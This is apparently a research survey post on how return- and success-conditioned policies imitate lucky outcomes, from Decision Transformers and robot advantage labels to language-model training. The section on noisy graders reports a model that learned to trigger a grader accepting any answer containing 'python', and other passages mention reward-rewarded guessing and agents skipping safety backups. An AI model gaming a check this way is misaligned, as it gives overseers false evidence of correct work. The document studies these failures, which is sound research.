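Wang and colleagues tested the method under real randomness only in the two-armed bandit in which the better arm is rarely tried. The method came close to the best possible result, but both arms have the same variance, so dividing by the spread doesn't change which arm looks better.

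Their other tests used standard robot and maze datasets with no added randomness. On these, they found that biasing the critic towards the better episodes generally helped. That is reasonable when high returns come from skill, but it would be risky in a casino. If returns above the critic's estimate had a weight of 0.7 and those below it 0.3, the critic would value the big gamble at −1 instead of −5.

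*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that Decision Transformers often change their behaviour very little when the command changes. Its method, Q-ALIGN DT, raises or lowers the command during training and applies a penalty if the critic's value for the proposed action moves in the opposite direction. Over nine robot datasets, the typical gap between the commanded and achieved scores was 9.0 for Q-ALIGN DT and 21.4 for the Decision Transformer.

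With an accurate critic, this should also discourage reliance on luck, because taking the big gamble at a command of 5 and mostly playing safe at a command of 1 would violate the required order. Yang and Zhang prove that under idealized conditions, the policy approaches the action with the highest critic value as the command grows, so at very high commands it behaves like a value-based method and ignores variance. They tested the method on standard robot and maze tasks without adding randomness, so its effect on the imitation of lucky strategies is still unknown.

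### Robots that ask for better than average

Kumar and colleagues tried conditioning on the advantage in 2019. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to real robots, using a policy from the company Physical Intelligence that takes camera images and a written instruction. A separate network estimates how many steps remain until the task succeeds, with a large penalty for failure. During training, actions with enough estimated advantage are labeled "Advantage: positive" and the rest are labeled negative. To run the robot, the operator adds "Advantage: positive" to its instructions.

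Practice on the robots more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour at folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failures. In one test, a policy that often folded a shirt with its collar facing down learned to fold it correctly 97% of the time. These physical tasks involve uncertainty, but the experiments don't separate the effect of removing luck from the other benefits of practice.

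How much luck remains in the label depends on how the advantage is calculated. In later training, Amin and colleagues add the rewards from the next 50 steps to the estimated value of the state the robot reaches, then subtract the estimated value of the starting state. This averages out luck after the fiftieth step, but a careless grip that happens to hold until then can still earn a positive label. In the first phase, they use the return of the whole episode, so all its luck stays in the label. They note that this estimate has higher variance but works well with large and diverse data.

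The gambling task shows how much this could matter. The recorded average is −2.17, and the table compares what a policy would learn from different labels:

| What counts as positive | Positive examples | Policy's average return |
|---|---|---|
| Action's true average is above −2.17 | Safe action only | 1 |
| Episode's return is above −2.17 | Safe action and all winning gambles | −1.38 |
| Episode's return is in the top tenth | Wins on the big gamble only | −5 |

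Amin and colleagues used a threshold of about 10% for folding T-shirts and shorts, where the main aim was to make a reliable but slow policy faster. That was sensible for laundry, but a strict threshold would select for luck if each label came from a single episode and the gambles were large.

*Value as Memory* (2026) uses a similar yes-or-no label and states that such conditioning is guaranteed to improve a policy when the probability of a positive label rises with the action's true advantage. The last row of the table breaks this condition, since the big gamble has the lowest average but is the only action that ever gets a positive label. *ROVE* (2026) applies the same approach to humanoid robots and labels an action positive if a learned critic's score puts it in the top 30%.

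Label errors already affect performance on real robots. In *ALIGN*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared π*0.6-style labels with human annotations of a bowl-stacking task. The labels missed 29% of the moments when the robot was making progress. Using a network to predict the label directly and strengthening the connection between the label and the robot's movements raised successes from 17 to 27 out of 30 attempts.

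However, the new labels measure progress towards finishing the task, not the average quality of an action. The policy was trained only on episodes that eventually succeeded, so a risky movement that usually ends in failure would appear in the data only when it worked or the robot recovered.

Zhou and Levine (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, found that the requested advantage often has little effect on the actions of ordinary advantage-conditioned policies. Across 20 simulated tasks, changing the requested advantage from the 10th to the 90th percentile altered the actions less than half as much as random sampling did. They also point out that a policy conditioned on a particular advantage avoids actions both better and worse than requested.

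Their method steers an ordinary imitator using the difference between the network's outputs at a high and a low requested advantage. Xu and colleagues use a similar subtraction for bandits. In theory, the method multiplies the data policy's probability for each action by exp(advantage/β), where a smaller β favours high-advantage actions more strongly. With correct advantages and β = 1, the policy in the gambling task would play safe 97% of the time and average 0.88.

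The courier's two roads have the same advantage, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same number. The policy would still choose the crossing as often as the data policy did, even in the version of the example where the van is wrecked.

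## How the size of the commanded return changes the gambling

Even without these repairs, an operator who keeps the recorded return as the label can choose which return to command. A moderate command stopped the crashes in the car-following test, but in the three-action task the policy still gambled a third of the time under a moderate command. Daniel Russo's *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* explains much of the difference.

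### When success is the real objective

Suppose first that an episode can only succeed or fail. For a given state, let Q be an action's success rate when the data policy makes the later choices, and let V be the data policy's average success rate from that state. By Bayes' rule, imitating only the successful episodes multiplies each action's probability by Q/V, so actions that succeed more often than average become more likely and those that succeed less often become less likely.

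In a one-step task, the new success rate works out as

V + (variance of Q) / V

The variance here measures how much success rates differ between actions, not how much the results of a single action vary. It can't be negative, so the success rate can't fall. Russo proves that in longer tasks, too, the new policy does at least as well as the data policy from every state. Brun and Sun extend the proof to tasks with rewards along the way.

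The guarantee holds even where luck decides most episodes, but the improvement can be very small. In one of Russo's examples, one arm succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%, and the data policy pulls each equally often. Imitating the successes raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which closes 1% of the gap to the better arm.

Russo argues that such failures are easy to notice because the policy hardly changes. He proves that the relative gain from changing one choice equals the chi-squared divergence between the two policies, which is the average squared relative change in the actions' probabilities. An operator can calculate this divergence without running the new policy. This is only partly reassuring, because in the bandit where the data policy rarely tried the better arm, imitation nearly tripled the average return, but the new policy still chose the worse arm half the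 time.

No success rate exceeds 1, so the factor Q/V can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/V. If 80% of the recorded episodes pass the test for success, no action's probability can rise by more than a quarter. If 1% pass, an action can become up to a hundred times as likely. A hard test can therefore change the policy much more than an easy one, for better or worse.

### A return threshold is a proxy

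When returns take many values, the operator has to decide what counts as success. Russo describes a faithful way to do this, in which the operator rescales the returns to lie between 0 and 1 and then labels each episode a success with a probability equal to its rescaled return. An episode with a rescaled return of 0.8, for example, has an 80% chance of being labeled a success. The success rate then equals the average rescaled return, so the guarantee also applies to the average return.

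In practice, people more often set a threshold and call every episode above it a success. Russo treats the threshold as a proxy, a stand-in for the real objective. An exact command, as given to a Decision Transformer, is also a yes-or-no test on the return, so his formula covers both:

(gain with the proxy) / (gain with the faithful label) = √(Ĩ / I) × Corr(A, Ã)

- I is the action-influence, which is the variance of the actions' success rates divided by the square of their mean. Ĩ is the same quantity for the proxy. The square root of their ratio is the gain in discrimination, or how much more sharply the proxy separates the actions.
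- A is an action's advantage under the real objective and Ã its advantage under the proxy. Their correlation over the data policy's choices is the alignment, which lies between −1 and 1.

The gain is the change in expected return when the new policy makes one choice and the data policy makes the rest. In a one-step task, this is the full change in expected return from switching policies. Discrimination is never negative, so it determines the size of the proxy's effect, while whether the proxy helps or harms depends only on alignment.

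### Ninety-nine volatile arms and a steady one

Russo illustrates the trade-off with a bandit of 100 arms whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine arms average 0.5, with rewards that tend to be near 0 or 1. The remaining arm is steady and averages 0.9. The data policy pulls every arm equally often, so it averages 0.504.

The volatile arms' rewards follow Beta distributions in which both parameters equal some number between 0.3 and 0.7, and lower numbers mean wider swings. The steady arm's parameters are 18 and 2. The table gives every volatile arm the middle value, 0.5, which makes the calculation short:

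| Threshold | Steady arm passes | A volatile arm passes | Policy picks the steady arm | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 2.0% | 0.508 |
| 0.85 | 80% | 25% | 3.1% | 0.512 |
| 0.95 | 25% | 14% | 1.7% | 0.507 |
| 0.97 | 11% | 11% | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% | 0.501 |

With the faithful label, the policy would choose the steady arm in 1.8% of pulls and average 0.507. With a threshold of 0.85, its improvement over the data policy is more than two and a half times as large, because the steady arm usually passes the threshold and the volatile arms usually don't. With a threshold above about 0.97, a volatile arm is more likely to pass than the steady one, and the policy does worse than the data policy.

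The effects are small in both directions. Even with the best threshold in the table, 97% of the pulls still go to the volatile arms, although always pulling the steady arm would average 0.9. The worst threshold lowers the average return by at most 0.004, because no arm averages less than 0.5. The example illustrates the shape of the curve well, but it is a poor guide to how much damage an extreme command can do.

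With a high threshold, the policy also favours some volatile arms over others. At a threshold of 0.99, an arm with the parameter 0.3 gets almost five times the weight of one with 0.7, although both average 0.5. This doesn't lower the average return, but the policy now prefers the arms with the highest variance, which is worse than being indifferent to variance.

An exact command does somewhat better than a threshold here. With an exact command of 0.9, the policy would choose the steady arm 5.2% of the time, because the volatile arms' many results close to 1 no longer count as successes.

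### The same formula on the gambling task

The gambling task of Paster and colleagues has the same pattern with much larger stakes. A command of 1 raises the average from the data policy's −2.17 to −0.17, and a command of 5, the top prize, lowers it to −5. After rescaling the returns, the faithful label gives an average of −1.69, a gain of 0.47. The formula then splits the effect of each command as follows:

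| Command | Gain in discrimination | Alignment | Change in average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.4 | −0.81 | −2.83 |
| 1 | 4.3 | 0.995 | +2.00 |
| −6 | 7.4 | −0.10 | −0.33 |
| −15 | 7.4 | −0.81 | −2.83 |

The command 1 is almost perfectly aligned because the actions' probabilities of producing a 1 (1, 1/2 and 0) fall in the same order as their average returns (1, −2.5 and −5), and both are fairly evenly spaced. The command 5 separates the actions more sharply but picks out the worst one. It also changes the policy three times as much as the command 1, measured by chi-squared divergence, so an operator who took a large change as a sign of improvement would choose the wrong command.

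A threshold of 1 works less well than the exact command 1, because it also admits the wins on the big gamble.

A moderate command can improve a lot on the data policy, but whether it does depends on losses that the command doesn't reflect. If the small gamble loses 600 instead of 6, a command of 1 raises the average only from about −101 to −99, whereas the faithful label, which reflects the larger loss, raises it to about −62.

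The formula is also hard to use for choosing a command in advance. Calculating the alignment requires the average return of each action, and an operator who had those averages could just take the best action. The formula does give a reason to distrust commands that few recorded episodes reached. Commands above every recorded return are a separate problem because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out, the training objective does not constrain what the policy does there.

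### A moderate command over two rounds

In a task with several steps, the remaining target changes as rewards arrive, so a command that is sensible at the start can become strange later. The following constructed example illustrates this.

The agent plays two rounds and chooses between two actions in each. The safe action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0, averaging 0.9. The gamble gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.25 and otherwise 0, averaging 0.5. The data policy picks each action half the time and averages a total of 1.4 over the two rounds. The operator commands a return of exactly 2, half the maximum of 4. In the recorded data, 31% of episodes had this return. Choosing the safe action twice produces it in 81% of episodes, so the command looks well chosen.

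If the agent starts with the safe action, the recorded episodes go on to reach 2 with probability 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.4175. Here 0.45 and 0.125 are the data policy's chances of earning 1 and 2 in the second round. If the agent starts with the gamble, the probability is 0.25 × 0.425 + 0.75 × 0.125 = 0.2, where 0.425 is the chance of earning nothing. The policy therefore gambles first with probability 0.2 / 0.6175, or 32% of the time. The same rule gives its behaviour in the second round:

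| What happened in round one | Remaining target | Choice in round two |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action paid 1 | 1 | Safe action always |
| Safe action paid nothing | 2 | Gamble always |
| Gamble paid 2 | 0 | Gamble 88%, safe action 12% |
| Gamble paid nothing | 2 | Gamble always |

After a bad first round, the policy always gambles, because only the gamble ever paid 2 in one round. After a win, the remaining target is 0. The gamble is more likely than the other action to pay nothing, so the policy still gambles 88% of the time, even though the other action pays 0.9 on average.

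These choices have different causes. The policy relies on luck when it gambles in the first round, since playing safe gives both a better chance of reaching 2 and a better average return. Gambling after the safe action fails and avoiding reward after a win are the right choices if only a return of exactly 2 counts. In both of these cases the policy does what the operator asked, though the operator presumably wanted something else.

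The policy averages 1.52, which is better than the data policy's 1.4 but well below the 1.8 from playing safe twice. It returns exactly 2 in 68% of episodes, also less often than playing safe twice would. It is hard to classify as risk-seeking or risk-averse, because whether it gambles in the second round depends on the result of the first.

Commanding "at least 2" removes the oddest behaviour. After a win, every choice meets the target, so the policy goes back to choosing each action half the time. But because a winning gamble can no longer overshoot the target, the policy now gambles on its first move 39% of the time, and its average return falls to 1.43.

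### Why text generation mostly escapes

Language model developers also use success conditioning. They sample many answers from a model, keep the ones that pass a check, and train the model to imitate them. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the next state is that text with the token added.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that this last step is deterministic, so all the randomness lies in the model's own choices. Li (2026), in *The Variance of Thought*, splits the variance of the return into policy and environment parts, and the environment part is zero for pure reasoning. A text that passed a consistent check once will pass it again. A policy that perfectly imitated the passing answers to a question would therefore produce the same mix of answers, and all of them would pass.

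In a stochastic environment, successful episodes visit favourable states more often than the new policy will. The policy imitates the actions but, as Russo puts it, "cannot re-create the luck". This mismatch also makes training errors more harmful. If the network's excess training error is Δ, its success rate differs from that of the perfectly trained policy by at most √(M × Δ / 2). M is the highest ratio, across all states, of how often the successful episodes visit a state to how often the perfectly trained policy does. For text, M is 1, so an excess error of 0.02 changes the success rate by at most 10 percentage points. If M were 4, the limit would be 20 points.

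### Right answers reached by guessing

Chance matters again when the model faces a new question. Suppose a model answers hard multiple-choice questions with four options. Half the time it reasons properly, and 90% of those answers are right. The other half of the time it guesses, and 25% of those answers are right. Guesses then make up 22% of its correct answers. Repeating a correct guess still works on the training question, because its answer hasn't changed, but a guess on a new question is right only one time in four. The answer key is like the trains at the courier's crossing, because the model can't tell beforehand which guess will match it.

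The answer "I don't know" never passes a check for correctness, so perfect success conditioning would remove it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, and proposes changing how existing benchmarks score answers. If a right answer were worth 1 and a wrong answer −1, a random guess among four options would be worth −0.5 on average, and "I don't know" would be worth 0. A pass-or-fail check hides this difference because it fails both a wrong answer and "I don't know", much as a commanded return of 1 hides the size of a gambling loss.

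Lucky correct answers are common in practice. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had another model read correct solutions to mathematics problems from three language models. Between 20% and 40% of these solutions contained flawed reasoning, such as guessing the answer or skipping necessary steps. They then trained one model with rewards for correct answers. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed near 30%, as one would expect when sound and flawed solutions earn the same reward.

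A solution can contain one invalid step and still reach the answer for mostly good reasons, so not every flawed solution is a lucky guess. Ding and colleagues also found that several judge models flagged trivial faults such as unsimplified fractions. Flawed solutions were useful early in training, when the model could produce few sound ones. Penalizing them as heavily as wrong answers slowed learning at first but gave better results later. Their final method scores a sound solution 1, a flawed solution with the correct answer 0, and a wrong one −1.

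Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, measured the luck more directly. They took solutions by two models, cut off the last 10% of the reasoning and had the model write a new ending. For short, correct solutions to hard problems, the new endings were right only 74% of the time on average. For longer correct solutions, they were right more often. Some of the failures may be slips in the final steps of sound reasoning, but either way a correct answer was weaker evidence of good reasoning than the reward implied.

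Like ESPER, Qian and colleagues replace the single recorded result with an average, in this case the average reward over eight new endings to each solution. A lucky guess near the end then receives little reward, and sound reasoning with a slip at the end receives more than zero. On the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics contest, this raised one model's score to 95.4%, compared with 91.5% for the usual training and 89.6% before training. The other model gained only one point, and the first model did slightly worse than with the usual method on one of two coding tests. Qian and colleagues also used scores on these same tests to choose which version of each trained model to report, so the figures are probably a little high.

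Averaging over new endings removes only the luck that comes after the cut-off point. When the cut is at 90% of the reasoning, any earlier guess stays in every ending. Moving the cut to 99% lowered the AIME score to 90.6%, because the text kept before the cut often already contained the answer. Cutting at 25% or earlier made the model worse than before training, because the average then measured mainly how hard the problem was.

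Bonuses for short answers, which developers use to save computing time, make the problem worse in much the same way as a high threshold. "Correct and short" is a stricter test than "correct", and short correct solutions are also the most likely to have been lucky. Qian and colleagues suspect that this is why such bonuses so often reduce accuracy.

### Noisy graders

The check itself can bring in chance. Suppose a grader accepts a wrong answer with probability *f* and rejects a right one with probability *m*, whatever the answer looks like. An action that leads to a right answer with probability Q then passes with probability

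*f* + (1 − *f* − *m*) × Q

This is linear in Q. As long as the error rates *f* and *m* add up to less than 1, the grader ranks the actions correctly and its alignment in Russo's formula is 1, so the errors reduce only its discrimination. With both error rates at 10%, one round of imitation keeps 80% of its gain if the model is right half the time, but only 44% if it is right a tenth of the time. If the grader sometimes rejects right answers but never accepts wrong ones, the gain is unchanged, because the remaining successes are a fair sample.

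*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty graders and found that random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, a model's score on a mathematics test rose from 4.8% to 72.0% even though the grader gave the wrong verdict on 40% of the training questions. Without those errors, it reached 75.9%. In a code-generation experiment, wrongly accepting answers did more damage than wrongly rejecting them at the same overall noise level. Another model, however, collapsed when the verdicts on 30% of the questions were wrong.

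Grading errors that depend on the answer are more dangerous because the model can learn to trigger them. In one experiment, a grader wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", and the trained model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean grader. This is closer to cheating than to luck because it works every time. In Russo's formula, the proxy is no longer aligned with the real objective. When the same kind of error occurred only half the time, the model didn't exploit it.

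The number of lucky passes counted depends on the stricter tests used to detect them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 programs that passed the tests used for training but failed a stricter set. About 48% were wrong. The others included acceptable programs that had failed because of a faulty stricter test, an invalid input or a timeout. Counting all 2,821 as lucky passes would therefore overestimate the problem by about a factor of two.

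### Models that use tools

Text generation is deterministic only while the model writes by itself. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the assumption of determinism fails for agents, because their next state also depends on users' replies, tool output and other feedback.

Suppose an agent updates a customer's database. In half the recorded runs it made a backup first, which always saved the data if something went wrong. In the other half it skipped the backup, and 2% of those runs lost the data. A policy trained only on the successful runs will skip the backup 49.5% of the time.

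Averaging over fresh attempts, as Qian and colleagues do, would expose the difference if the developer could repeat the update often enough. This is easy for a mathematics solution. Li notes that separating an agent's skill from chance in a stochastic environment requires repeating the same action from the same state, and that nobody has yet worked out how many repetitions are needed. Repetition may be impossible for real agents because, as Oh and colleagues observe, actions such as sending an email or deleting a file can't be undone.

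One proposed score needs no repetition. It compares the probability a trained model gives an action with the probability the model gave it before reinforcement learning. In theory, the logarithm of this ratio is proportional to the action's advantage, even in a stochastic environment. But this holds only if training found the policy that maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. A model that had learned from its successful runs to skip backups wouldn't meet that condition, and the score could reflect the same mistake.

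## Policies retrained on their own lucky episodes

A developer can retrain a policy on the episodes it produces. Some of these episodes will be lucky, so the retrained policy might gamble more than the last one. But if the first round of training already reduced gambling, the new episodes will contain fewer gambles to copy, and gambling might fade instead. Which happens depends mostly on the commands the policy receives while it collects the new episodes.

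### The loop

Srivastava and colleagues' upside-down reinforcement learning is a loop of this kind. The agent repeatedly tries to match or beat its best episodes so far. Its store of training episodes has a fixed size, so a new episode gets in only if it beats an old one. The online Decision Transformer works similarly but starts with existing records instead of random play.

Srivastava and colleagues expect chance to help the agent match or beat its best returns. Their expectation holds for chance in the agent's own choices, but not for luck in the environment.

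They also mention that storing only the best episodes may leave the agent unable to follow commands for low returns by the end of training, because it saw examples of them only at the start. An operator may therefore be unable to fall back on a modest command later.

### A perfect policy that gets worse

In *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) studied a simplified loop in which each round uses only the latest policy's episodes, with unlimited data and perfect training. In their counterexample, the agent makes one move, A or B, and ends in place A or place B. The command names one of the two places at random. Move A leads to place A with probability 0.6 and otherwise to place B, while move B leads to place B with probability 0.6 and otherwise to place A.

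The best policy always makes the move that matches the command, and it succeeds 60% of the time. Suppose the loop starts from this policy. A thousand episodes then look like this:

| Where the episode ended | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Place A | 300 | 200 |
| Place B | 200 | 300 |

The training step labels each episode by where it ended, whatever the command was. Of the 500 episodes that ended in A, 200 began with move B. These were failed attempts to reach B, but they count as good examples of reaching A. The new policy therefore makes the matching move only 60% of the time, and its success rate falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%.

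Further rounds of retraining leave the policy at 52%. A loop that starts from random moves also ends at 52%, so retraining barely improves on the 50% of random play. When Štrupl and colleagues ran the example with 10,000 episodes per round, the policy changed in the first round and then stayed the same apart from sampling noise.

The retraining loop provably can't converge to the best policy whenever two commands share no best action one step before the deadline and every action has some chance of fulfilling either command. Many stochastic tasks meet both conditions.

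### Averaging and improving

*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) helps explain why by splitting each round of training into two steps. The first averages the agent's behaviour over all the commands it received. The second multiplies each action's average probability by its chance of producing the desired outcome, then rescales the results. The second step improves the policy, but the first can worsen it by a larger amount.

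In the two-place example, averaging always gives an even mix of moves, because the agent receives each command half the time. The improvement step raises the matching move to 60%, and the next round of averaging brings it back to 50%.

Their correction removes the averaging. The developer also trains an imitator on the same episodes, without a command, and divides the conditioned policy's probabilities by the imitator's. This ratio is proportional to each action's chance of producing the commanded outcome. The developer then multiplies the old policy for that command by the ratio to get the new policy. In the two-place example, if the policy starts with random moves, the matching move's share would rise from 50% to 60%, 69% and 77% in successive rounds, and continue towards 100%.

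A stricter version also discards episodes in which the old policy would have behaved very differently under the new label. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that this version comes close to the best policy, but they left the filter out of their main experiments because it seemed unnecessary in practice.

On standard goal-reaching tasks, the correction improved results by a median of only 3%. Skewing the tasks so that some actions were much more common in the data raised the median improvement to 149%, and skewing the goals raised it to 62%. The paper suggests that the usual benchmarks may be easy by accident because their data are close to uniform.

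The correction makes the agent better at producing the commanded outcome, so it does not protect against a bad command. In the gambling task of Paster and colleagues, a corrected policy commanded to get a return of 5 would still always take the big gamble, because no other action can return 5.

### What holds when there is little randomness

Three years after publishing the counterexample, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) examined why the loop often works anyway. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* proves that after one round in a deterministic environment, the agent carries out every command that is achievable from its current state, provided that the first policy tried every action.

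They also prove that, for any fixed number of rounds, the agent's success rate gets arbitrarily close to the best possible rate as the environment approaches determinism. For unlimited rounds, the general case remains open, but they prove the same result if episodes can start in every relevant combination of state and command, or if each such combination has only one best action.

One of the explicit bounds, for tasks with a single best action throughout, applies only below a certain level of randomness, which can be very low. For a single choice with two equally likely commands, the limit is about a 10% chance of an unusual result. For ten-step episodes that always start in the same state, it is about one in 60,000 at each step. The retraining loop may well work at higher levels, but this bound doesn't guarantee it.

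The numerical example suggests that more rounds of retraining aren't always better. An agent moves between three positions and must reach the one named in its command. Retraining improved its success rate when there was little randomness and made it worse when there was a lot. When one move in eight could go wrong, the rate rose sharply, peaked within about the first three rounds, and then slowly declined. A developer who tracks the success rate could stop near the peak.

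### The gambling task with the command fixed at 1

The gambling task is highly stochastic, but an operator who wants only one return can avoid the averaging problem by giving the same command every time. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that, if each update is exact, the retraining loop then approaches the policy most likely to achieve that return.

The figures below are illustrations, not experimental results. In them, episodes are unlimited, training is perfect, the command is exactly 1 in every round, and each round after the first uses only the newest policy's episodes. The safe action always returns 1 and the small gamble returns 1 half the time, so the odds in favour of the safe action double every round.

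| Round | Gambling, even original data | Average return | Gambling, mostly gambling data | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | −0.17 | 69% | −1.42 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 0.30 | 53% | −0.85 |
| 3 | 1/9 | 0.61 | 36% | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1/17 | 0.79 | 22% | 0.23 |

The right-hand columns start from data from people who chose the safe action only 10% of the time. Lowering the sampling temperature made the policy worse on this data, but retraining corrects it because new episodes replace the old behavior in the training data.

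The agent has to play real gambles to learn this. With the even data and 1,000 episodes per round, it would take the small gamble about 765 times before the habit died out, and lose about half of those. The size of the loss doesn't affect how quickly the habit dies out.

Retraining removes gambles that rarely fail much more slowly. If one in a hundred trips on the courier's second road ends in a crash, each round reduces the odds of taking that road by only 1%, and its share would take about 220 rounds to fall below 10%. With 100 trips per round, the courier would crash nearly 60 times in that period. Retraining is therefore least useful against rare disasters, which are probably what an operator most wants to prevent.

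Fading also depends little on average returns. Suppose the level crossing brings 100, 30 or 5 parcels with equal probability, for an average of 45, while the ring road always brings 30. With the command fixed at 30, the crossing's share still falls from 1/4 to 1/10 to 1/28. The loop favours whichever action most reliably produces the command. Here that is the steady action, but the loop would favour a volatile action that sometimes hit the command if the steady one missed it.

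### When the command follows the highest return

If the operator commands the highest return seen so far, which is 5 in the gambling task, the policy takes the big gamble every time and averages −5. The next round's records contain only big gambles, half of them wins, so the highest return is still 5 and the policy never changes.

The full method of Srivastava and colleagues could also hide the problem. If the store holds the best 100 of 600 typical random episodes, all 100 are wins on the big gamble. New losses never enter the store, so the stored episodes average 5 while the agent averages −5. Lowering the command to 1 wouldn't help, since the store no longer contains an episode that returned 1.

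Štrupl and colleagues argue that favouring high returns is likely to backfire when high returns are unlikely even with the best play, moderate returns are easy to reach, and attempts at high returns can lead to a dead end. They also describe a case where it helps, in which the return is always 0 or 1 and training uses only stretches that run to the end of an episode. The store then fills with episodes in which the agent was told to get 1 and did, and the loop becomes an older method that does converge to the best policy.

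Games with only a win or a loss fit this second case. In the rough estimate for Connect Four, if sound play always wins and stacking wins one game in five, a second round of training would cut stacking from one game in six to one in 26. Commanding a high return is harmless in win-or-loss games because the best policy is also the most likely to achieve it.

### Keeping some of the original data

In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Sam Marks (2022) considers agents that first imitate people and then also learn from their own episodes. Such an agent may start out safe because people avoid certain actions, such as knocking over a vase, even when the reward doesn't penalise them. But after enough rounds, broken vases or deception could come to look normal. As a simple safeguard, Marks suggests drawing a fixed share of the training data, such as half, from the original human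 records in every round.

In the gambling task, this safeguard also preserves the original bad habits. Suppose half the data always come from the original random policy and half from the newest one, with the command fixed at 1 and the other assumptions as before. If *g* is the gamble's share in one round, its share in the next is

(1/3 + *g*) / (3 − *g*)

The share of gambling falls from 33% to 25%, then 21%, and settles at about 18%. The average return settles at 0.36. Keeping a tenth of the original data would reduce gambling to about 3%.

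Mixing random actions into the policy has a similar effect. Štrupl and colleagues use such a mixture to prove their stability result without the two special cases, but they note that the agent then never becomes optimal. If a tenth of its actions were random, the agent in this task would keep gambling about 10% of the time. Some of those gambles would be the big one, which the command 1 alone would have eliminated.

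Marks limits his idea to tasks where people can demonstrate a safe baseline, so random play is an unfair test of it. If the demonstrators chose the safe action 98% of the time and each gamble 1% of the time, keeping half their data would hold gambling at about 0.3% for a commanded return of 1. But for a commanded return of 5, the policy would still always take the big gamble, because the demonstrators' few wins are the only records with that return.

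Marks is most interested in the version that uses a percentile of past returns, such as the 95th, as the command and raises it as the agent improves. With the careful people's data, the 95th percentile is 1, so a few lucky wins don't affect the command. With the random data, a sixth of the episodes return 5, so the 95th percentile is 5 and the agent gambles from the first round on.

Marks also expects new behaviour to spread slowly, which would give people time to step in. That fits a command of 1, where the shares change gradually, but under a command of 5, exact training raises the big gamble's share from a third to 100% in a single round. The change would at least be reversible, because the kept records, which make up half the training data, would still include people or programs that had played safe. If the operator noticed the losses and lowered the command to 1, the agent would go back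 to playing safe two thirds of the time.

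## What a satisficer or a quantilizer would do with the same choices

A moderate command appeals partly because it resembles two older designs. In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Marks compares an agent to a satisficer if its commanded return is fixed, and to a quantilizer if the command is a percentile of past returns. A third version makes an episode exponentially more likely as its return rises. This version worries Marks more, because it can make an action with a very high reward common even if it was rare in the data.

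The case for moderation is clearest for a language model whose answers people score. Some of the highest-scoring answers may have got their scores by exploiting the raters' biases. If the operator commands a high score that people regularly reach, the model mostly imitates ordinary good answers. Some of those will also exploit the raters, but probably fewer.

Chance is a separate problem from the flawed score in that argument. A policy choosing between one sure point and a 1% chance of ten will gamble if commanded to reach 10, as though it could expect to win, but will take the sure point if commanded to reach 1. Commanding the lower return only partly works in the gambling task of Paster and colleagues, because the small gamble can also yield 1 and the policy may still take that gamble.

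### The gambling task with other agents

Each agent in the table chooses among the same three actions. The comparison assumes that the satisficers and quantilizers know the true odds, that a satisficer picks at random among the actions it accepts, and that a quantilizer's base distribution is the random data policy.

| Agent | What it does | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Return-conditioned policy, command 1 | Safe action 2/3, small gamble 1/3 | −0.17 |
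| Satisficer, expected return of at least 1 | Safe action always | 1 |
| Satisficer, at least a 50% chance of 1 or more | Each action 1/3 | −2.17 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 1/3 | Safe action always | 1 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 2/3 | Safe action 1/2, small gamble 1/2 | −0.75 |

Both kinds of agent can avoid gambling completely, but both can also gamble more than the return-conditioned policy does.

### What a satisficer's standard applies to

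When the standard applies to the expected return, the operator doesn't need to set it precisely, because any standard above −2.5 and up to 1 excludes both gambles. At −2.5 the small gamble becomes acceptable, and at −5 every option is acceptable.

The satisficer that requires only a 50% chance of 1 or more accepts all three actions. It correctly estimates that each gamble fails half the time, but its standard ignores the size of the loss, so it would still accept the big gamble if the loss were 15,000 instead of 15. The return-conditioned policy also ignores the size of the loss. It does better here because it gives the safe action twice the weight of the small gamble, whereas this satisficer treats all the actions it accepts as equally good.

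Requiring a 51% chance of meeting the target would rule out both gambles. But even a 95% requirement would allow an action with a 99% chance of returning 1 and a 1% chance of losing 2,000.

In *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes*, Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2016) argue that expected return is not always a suitable standard and give an algorithm that optimizes a quantile of the outcomes instead. With these three actions, the choice depends on which quantile the agent maximizes. The 25th percentile is 1 for the safe action, −6 for the small gamble and −15 for the big one, so an agent that maximizes it takes the safe action. An agent that maximizes the 75th percentile always takes the big gamble, where that percentile is 5, compared with 1 for each of the other two actions.

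The operator might also set a standard that no action can meet. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies this case with a rule called Risk-sensitive Satisficing. The rule scores each action by multiplying its share of past tries by its average result minus the standard. An agent could use the rule by always taking the action with the highest score.

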